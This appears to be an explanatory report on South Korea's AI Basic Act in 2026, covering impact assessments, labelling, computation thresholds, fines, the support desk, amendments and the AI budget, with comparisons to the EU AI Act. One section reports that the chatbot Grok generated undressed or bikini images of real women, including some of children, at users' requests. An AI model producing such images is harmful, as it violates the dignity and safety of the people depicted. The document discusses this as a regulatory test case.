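The critics are right about how the Korean Act assigns duties and whom it protects. In its own AI Action Plan, the government tells the ministry to amend the Act so that it protects the "affected person" instead of the "user", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. CCIA, which disagrees with the critics about nearly everything else in the Act, also wanted "user" redefined to mean the person who finally receives the product, not a business that builds AI into its own service.

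They disagree on the remedy. Park would limit impact assessments at first to public bodies that use AI, and leave much of the rest to sector-specific laws. Chang also wants separate laws for fields such as health and labour, but her reason is that she thinks a ministry whose main work is promoting industry will not regulate it. She objects that the ministry assigned impact assessments to its own agencies and shut out the human rights commission. She says the draft rules covered privacy and discrimination but not the right to health or rights at work. The commission wanted operators to repeat an assessment before any significant change to a system, and public bodies to be able to request the documents.

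On participation, the ministry answered that the draft decree reflected the opinions of civic groups as well as industry (Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*). The national AI committee also met People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Digital Justice Network, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds civil society meeting on AI basic society*, though meetings are weak evidence of influence. But Chang credits the campaigners with some provisions of the Act itself, including the impact assessment and the definition of an affected person.

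A draft amendment to the decree in May 2026 did add job seekers to the groups "vulnerable" to AI, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains. The reason was that they may lack access to expensive AI services, not that employers use AI to judge them. Article 35 requires impact assessments to take account of vulnerable groups, so the change might still help the rejected applicant a little if the developer chooses to carry out an assessment.

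### What a label does for someone in a fake image

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok produced the images, including some of children, and many appeared publicly on X. The worst of this happened before the Korean Act took effect on 22 January, but the case is a good test of what the Act would do for a Korean victim today.

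As an operator, xAI would have to disclose that a realistic image came from AI. That disclosure would matter a lot for a forged video of a politician, and might matter for a sexual image if a blackmailer claimed it was genuine. But even when viewers know that a sexual image is fake, the woman in it has still had it passed around, and the label does not take it down or prevent the next one.

A woman shown in a sexual deepfake made with Grok meets the Act's definition of an affected person, but no article gives her a claim against xAI. She could complain to the ministry, which might treat the case as a human rights violation and investigate despite the grace period. It would still have to find a breach, and a properly labelled sexual image does not breach Article 31. Article 32 might help her more, since it requires operators of high-performance AI to assess and reduce risks, and this sort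 of abuse is easy to foresee. That would depend on whether Grok meets the computation test and whether its image generator counts as part of the same system. She can also turn to Korea's criminal law on sexual deepfakes against the person who typed the request.

European law did little better in January 2026, when its labelling duties had not started. But the EU has since banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, as Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화*. Such a ban applies to the company that offers the tool, even before there is a victim. The critics' argument for prohibiting some uses is much stronger here than in the airport case, because the harm lies in what the system makes and disclosure does not remove it.

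### The computation thresholds

The Korean decree applies the safety duties in Article 32 to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the threshold is the total for the whole training. Some accounts, including Min's, wrongly give the figure as operations "per second", which would measure the computers' speed rather than the amount of work they did. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the Korean threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

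The EU's threshold for training computation is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's 10²⁶. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on), then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU threshold and just below the Korean one.

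The two thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market. Its provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Korea's rule applies to a system above 10²⁶ only if it also uses state-of-the-art AI technology and its risks could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights.

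Park says no Korean model reaches the 10²⁶ threshold. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but treats them as speculative because outsiders have to infer the figures. Newer American models have probably passed the threshold too. But Park identifies no model that the ministry has found to meet all three conditions, and computation is only one of them.

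The human rights commission asked the ministry to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ training operations, partly because no system in Korea reached the higher figure, but the ministry declined. A lower threshold would cover more foreign models, though perhaps still no Korean ones, and the ministry could still decide that a model didn't meet one of the other conditions. Kim and Omaar make the opposite complaint, that the threshold creates a reporting burden and adds little accountability. Park's criticism applies to both the Korean and EU laws. A count of training operations leaves out the computation that models use while answering, which increasingly adds to their ability.

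### Fines, start dates and the EU's postponement

| | Korea's AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | Several, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and school, and AI that makes sexual images without consent |
| High-risk AI ("high-impact" in Korea) | Use in a listed area with a potentially significant effect; guidelines limit hiring and some other areas to full automation | Listed uses, including hiring, and safety components of certain products; exceptions for minor tasks |
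| Duties on organisations that use AI on others | No specific duties; the ministry treats them as users | Human oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to affected people |
| General-purpose models | No separate category; safety duties for any system that reaches 10²⁶ operations and meets two further conditions | Documentation and copyright duties; extra safety duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ |
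| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars) | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start dates | 22 January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | Bans from February 2025, general-purpose models from August 2025, labelling from August 2026, high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than Korea's, though the usual comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the EU reserves its 7% maximum for banned practices. For most other breaches, including missing labels, the limit is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of 300 million euros for a breach that carries a maximum fine of 30 million won in Korea.

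Min called the suspension of fines a "multi-year" grace period before the ministry had settled its length, and he gave too little weight to the ministry's power to order a company to stop. But his description fits the first year fairly well, because investigations are mostly suspended too. The human rights commission objected that the decree created exceptions to fact-finding investigations that the Act did not authorise, a legal problem that will outlast the grace period. It asked the ministry to delete the exceptions.

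In July 2026 the EU complicated the critics' comparison by postponing its high-risk duties, which were due to start in August. Lee and Nam give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Korea's duties for high-impact AI were already in force, so its timetable is currently stricter than the EU's, although the text of the EU Act is stricter.

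The EU's delay supports the companies' argument on timing. They had said Korea would be alone in applying such duties, and for high-risk AI they were largely right. The delay does not support their wider request to postpone the labelling and safety duties too, because the EU's labelling rules started in August, the same month it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The delay also gives little support to the case for lighter duties. Hwawoo, whose advice Lee and Nam quote, told companies that the EU had postponed the deadline but kept the requirements. An employer in the EU must still be ready to explain its decisions to rejected applicants by December 2027, while the Korean Act sets employers no such deadline.

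## The first year in force, 2026

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, one day after the ministry published its final guidelines. Companies could take questions to the ministry's support desk at the Korea AI and Software Industry Association in Seoul. A photograph in Yoon Hyun-sung's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'* (2026) shows the desk's sign at the association's entrance that day. Placing the desk with an industry association may have reassured some of the start-ups that did not want to give the government internal information.

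In 2025, industry warned that Korea would be the first country to apply a law like the AI Basic Act in full. Six months after the Act took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) called it the world's second in its headline. Both descriptions make sense, because the EU passed its law earlier but is phasing it in, while Korea applied its duties on generative, high-impact and high-performance AI on a single day.

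Korea's lead was smaller in practice, both because the ministry had suspended fines and because companies' duties were in force for at least nine months without final notices on how to fulfil them. Two ministry notices were supposed to explain how to carry out the duties for high-impact AI and the safety duties for high-performance AI. The ministry put the first out for comment in March and the second in July, but had issued neither by 29 October, according to Park Dong-hae's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026).

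### What companies asked the support desk

By late September the desk had received 461 online consultations, as Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*. The most common topic was the transparency duties in Article 31, with 212 consultations (46%), while another 117 (25%) were about whether a system is high-impact.

One labelling rule, the extra notice that BSA called redundant in 2025, causes particular trouble. A company whose app makes illustrations may mark each picture invisibly, in the file's metadata, but must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made it. Companies complain that the notice makes invisible marking almost pointless, since they would choose it to avoid showing users a message.

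The complaint seems overstated, because one sentence in an app is less intrusive than a label on every picture. A different weakness of the rule is that the notice goes to the person using the app, who probably already knows that AI makes the pictures. Someone who later receives a picture sees no label, and learns that AI made it only if their software reads the metadata and nobody has removed it. This is less of a problem for realistic deepfakes, which need a recognisable label in any case.

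Jo quotes an unnamed lawyer who objects that the Act itself does not distinguish visible from invisible marks and places the marking duty on operators in general. The lawyer would place the duty on the companies that develop the models, rather than those that build services on them, because the developers have the technical means to add an invisible watermark.

In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, sent the ministry 19 requests for changes, including a change to the definition of generative AI. The Act defines it as AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The federation fears that this could include software that only predicts a probability or recommends a product, which would then need an advance notice and a label. It wants the definition limited to AI whose purpose is to make things like text, pictures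 and video.

The desk's figures help identify confusing rules, but they are poor evidence about compliance. Companies that ask how to label their output already know they may have to, while those that never contact the desk may have good legal advice or may not know about Article 31. The total counts only online consultations, and one company could account for several. The 117 questions about high-impact AI were also not requests for formal rulings, which operators must make to the ministry separately.

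### The argument over "significant effect"

Those 117 questions arise from the phrase "significant effect", which Article 2 does not define. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Jo that what counts as significant can depend on who is judging. Because whether the duties apply depends on the phrase, Sun wants it defined in the statute or in a binding regulation, and thinks a ministry notice is not enough.

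The ministry is instead revising its guideline to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. It aims to publish the new version in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026).

A guideline is quicker to change, and the ministry can add examples as new products appear. But Sun has the better argument on predictability, because a company could follow the guideline and still lose in court. Lawyers seem to be allowing for this risk. The current guideline covers hiring AI only when it is fully automated, but Lee Kwang-wook of the law firm Hwawoo, in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), tells companies to look closely at any AI that makes or significantly influences decisions about people in hiring, lending, insurance or medicine.

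At a seminar on 16 November, which Kim Dong-won (2026) describes in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won listed cases where it is unclear whether AI counts as high-impact under the Act. The Act mentions loan decisions, but it is unclear whether setting an insurance premium or trading shares automatically for a customer also counts. It mentions hiring, but not what happens to people after they are hired. Where an employee looks at an AI score before deciding, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result. Kang asked for companies to be able to tell in advance which cases are high-impact, not for all of these to be included. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may fall outside the legal definition.

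Drug companies have a similar problem because they cannot tell whether the guideline's exemption for AI used as a research tool covers software that searches for candidate drugs or predicts whether a compound is toxic. The federation wants the ministry to list such uses, at least those before clinical trials, as examples of AI that is not high-impact. This request looks easy to meet, since the guideline already exempts research tools.

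### AI that a company builds for itself

Kang's most important example is a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The Act applies to companies that provide AI, or products and services using it. The bank could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it is neither a developer nor a deployer under the Act. It would then not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang did not say this reading was correct, but wanted the law to rule it out, because people cannot challenge an AI decision they don't know about.

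This would leave the loan applicant worse off than a job applicant whose employer buys a screening tool. The company selling that tool is an operator and has some duties if the tool is high-impact. If the bank built its own system and is not an operator, nobody has duties under the Act. The loan applicant would have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Act, whose rights on automated decisions apply only if no human takes part.

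The first of the Federation of Korean Industries' 19 requests concerns in-house AI. Many corporate groups now build AI for their own staff and share it among affiliates. Because each affiliate is a separate legal entity, this sharing could count as providing AI to another company. The federation wants it treated as internal use if the group meets security and management requirements.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The federation excludes high-impact AI from its request, so a bank's loan-screening system could remain covered while a tool that summarises internal documents would not be. Lee Kwang-wook already reads the Act as not covering a company whose employees only use generative AI in that way. A rule based on whom the AI affects as well as where the software runs could probably satisfy both Kang and the federation, but it would still need a usable definition of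 high-impact AI.

The federation also wants to split duties between developers and deployers. If one company sells a general office AI and another turns it into a high-impact service, the second company would have to manage the risks it created. At present the developer only has to make an effort to give the deployer information. The federation would require developers to provide it and, in exchange, end the requirement to publish the main points of high-impact safeguards. Deployers would learn more, but rejected applicants and civil-society groups would lose one of their few sources of information.

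Jung Joon-hwa, the parliamentary researcher who had criticised the definition of high-impact AI in 2025, raised the problem of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, at the seminar. An agent may take many steps quickly, and it can be hard to find afterwards which one went wrong. Jung wants records that allow investigators to reconstruct an accident, and rules on who is responsible if a model was sound when supplied but developed a fault after further training or an update. Jung would also identify in advance which actions need human approval, because checking only the finished work may be too late and approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

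Jung also pointed out that the Act does little to compensate victims, and suggested linking it to existing liability law and insurance. But Jung wanted the social and economic effects of any new regulation assessed before parliament adopts it.

### Amendments and bills

Parliament amended the Act before it took effect, passing the changes on 30 December 2025. The government promulgated them on 20 January 2026. The provisions reorganising the national AI committee and supporting AI specialists took effect with the Act on 22 January. The rest followed on 21 July, after the government had revised the decree.

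The amendment mostly promotes AI. Public bodies must now give priority to AI products and services when they buy. According to Shin & Kim, the draft of the revised decree applied this priority to products that the Korea AI and Software Industry Association has confirmed as using AI, and to others that the ministry names. A hiring tool can therefore qualify because it contains AI, even if no one has checked whether it is high-impact.

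The amendment also promises "vulnerable groups", meaning people who have difficulty using AI, a say in policy, and it allows the state to pay some or all of the cost of their AI services. The draft decree included in these groups disabled people, people aged 65 or over, recipients of basic welfare, women who have interrupted their careers, farmers, and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. Other provisions support AI research institutes and investment in start-ups. None of the changes that Shin & Kim list settles the arguments over labels or high-impact AI.

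Lawmakers took up some of those arguments in the summer. Between 22 June and 3 August they filed nine bills to amend the Act, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. Ahn describes eight, including these seven:

| Lead sponsor | Proposed change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won (People Power Party) | The state could designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety | Tighter |
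| Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | Operators would set limits on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems | Tighter |
| Chae Hyun-il (Democratic Party) | Public bodies would review the security of AI before using it, control its access to their systems and prevent data leaks | Tighter |
| Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive Party) | AI that significantly affects job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management would be high-impact | Tighter |
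| Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | Simple editing, such as colour correction or generating a background, would need no label | Looser |
| Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party) | Developers would add machine-readable marks, and deployers would add labels that people can recognise | Mostly looser |
| Lee Hoon-ki (Democratic Party) | The Act would state that companies may use non-personal data to train AI | Looser |

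The eighth bill would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups. On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were before parliament's science committee and the other two were still open for public comment.

Democratic Party lawmakers sponsored bills in both directions, as did People Power Party lawmakers. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill is hard to classify because it would relieve each company of part of the work but might leave a picture with both kinds of mark, where the present rules require only one mark and a notice. Having both would help a person who receives the picture from someone else. Kim Woo-young's exemption for colour correction is reasonable, but the one for generated backgrounds is riskier, because placing a real person in front of an invented crowd can change what a photograph means.

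Jeon's bill would close the gap that Kang identified between hiring and later decisions about workers. It might have less effect than intended if the ministry limited the new area to full automation, as it did with hiring. The Act would also still treat an employer that buys the software as a user. None of the eight bills, as Ahn describes them, gives affected persons a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses AI on them.

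Another amendment, on training data, went further. Lee Kyung-tae (2026) reported on 13 October, in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*, that it had passed and had created a legal basis for two changes. Training data produced in government projects must go to AI Hub, a shared data platform, and a single service will show where public and private data can be found. It is unclear which stage the amendment had passed. Lee's reference to an established legal basis suggests parliament's final vote, but Korean headlines also use "passed" for approval by a committee or the cabinet. The amendment concerns the supply of data, not the duties in dispute.

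### A plan for AI laws, and the budget

Lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four-year term. The national AI committee tried to bring some order to this on 6 November by approving a framework for AI legislation. Kim's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026) describes the framework, which puts the AI Basic Act at the centre of the system. Where the Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its detailed rules rather than write a new one. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair, said this would make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (Jo's *하정우 부위원장* (2026)).

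The main exception is defence and national security. The AI Basic Act does not apply there, so the committee will first consider a separate law. The science minister had mentioned that option in December 2024, and almost two years later the government was still only planning for it. The framework also allows for a new law on AI data centres.

The framework prioritizes clearer standards for companies over new duties, but it allows quick legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. This approach is closer to what industry asked for than to what civil-society groups wanted. For example, a duty to limit what AI agents may do might have to wait until ministers accept that the danger is real. The committee will check whether ministries follow the framework, but it cannot stop lawmakers from filing their own bills.

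In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken in favour of moderating the pace of frontier AI, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected the idea for Korea. Park Jong-jin (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'* that Bae argued a country that is catching up cannot adjust its speed the way a leading country can. He wanted to speed up research and industrial use while having effective safeguards.

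The ministry's proposed budget for 2027 would give AI performance and infrastructure 224 times as much money as AI safety and trust, up from 36 times in 2024. Performance and infrastructure, which includes models, computing and data, would get 6.149 trillion won (about 4.1 billion dollars). Safety and trust, which includes testing, deepfake countermeasures and impact assessment, would get 27.4 billion won (about 18 million dollars). The Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained these figures from the ministry, and Park Jong-jin published them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (2026).

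The ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety somewhat, because computers cost much more than safety tests. A single project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and without it the ratio would still be about 84 to 1. Safety spending would grow by 36% from 2026, while spending on performance and infrastructure would grow by 116%. The ministry responsible for both has not finished its notice on the safety of the most powerful models.

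### When fines could begin

The first year of the suspension of fines ends on 22 January 2027. The ministry promised "at least" a year, and Park Dong-hae still described the period that way in late October 2026. The promise sets no end date, so the ministry could continue the suspension without breaking it. Amazon Web Services, a member of BSA, has praised Korea's decision to guide companies rather than punish them in the first year as a model for other countries (Sim Jae-min, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). A company that the Act regulates can be expected to like this approach, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach works.

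The best reason for an extension is the unfinished guideline on high-impact AI. If the ministry starts imposing fines in January but does not publish the new guideline until June, a lender that sells its loan-screening software to other lenders might wrongly decide that the software is not high-impact and give them no advance notice. This is one of the few breaches for which the ministry can fine a company at once, so it could fine the lender under a test that it was still rewriting.

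The same reason does not apply to every duty. A company that runs an ordinary chatbot knows it is offering generative AI, and a foreign company can check its revenue and user numbers against the thresholds for appointing a representative. In January, the ministry could begin fining companies that breach the duties on generative AI and representatives, but wait for the new guideline before fining those that misjudge whether their AI is high-impact.
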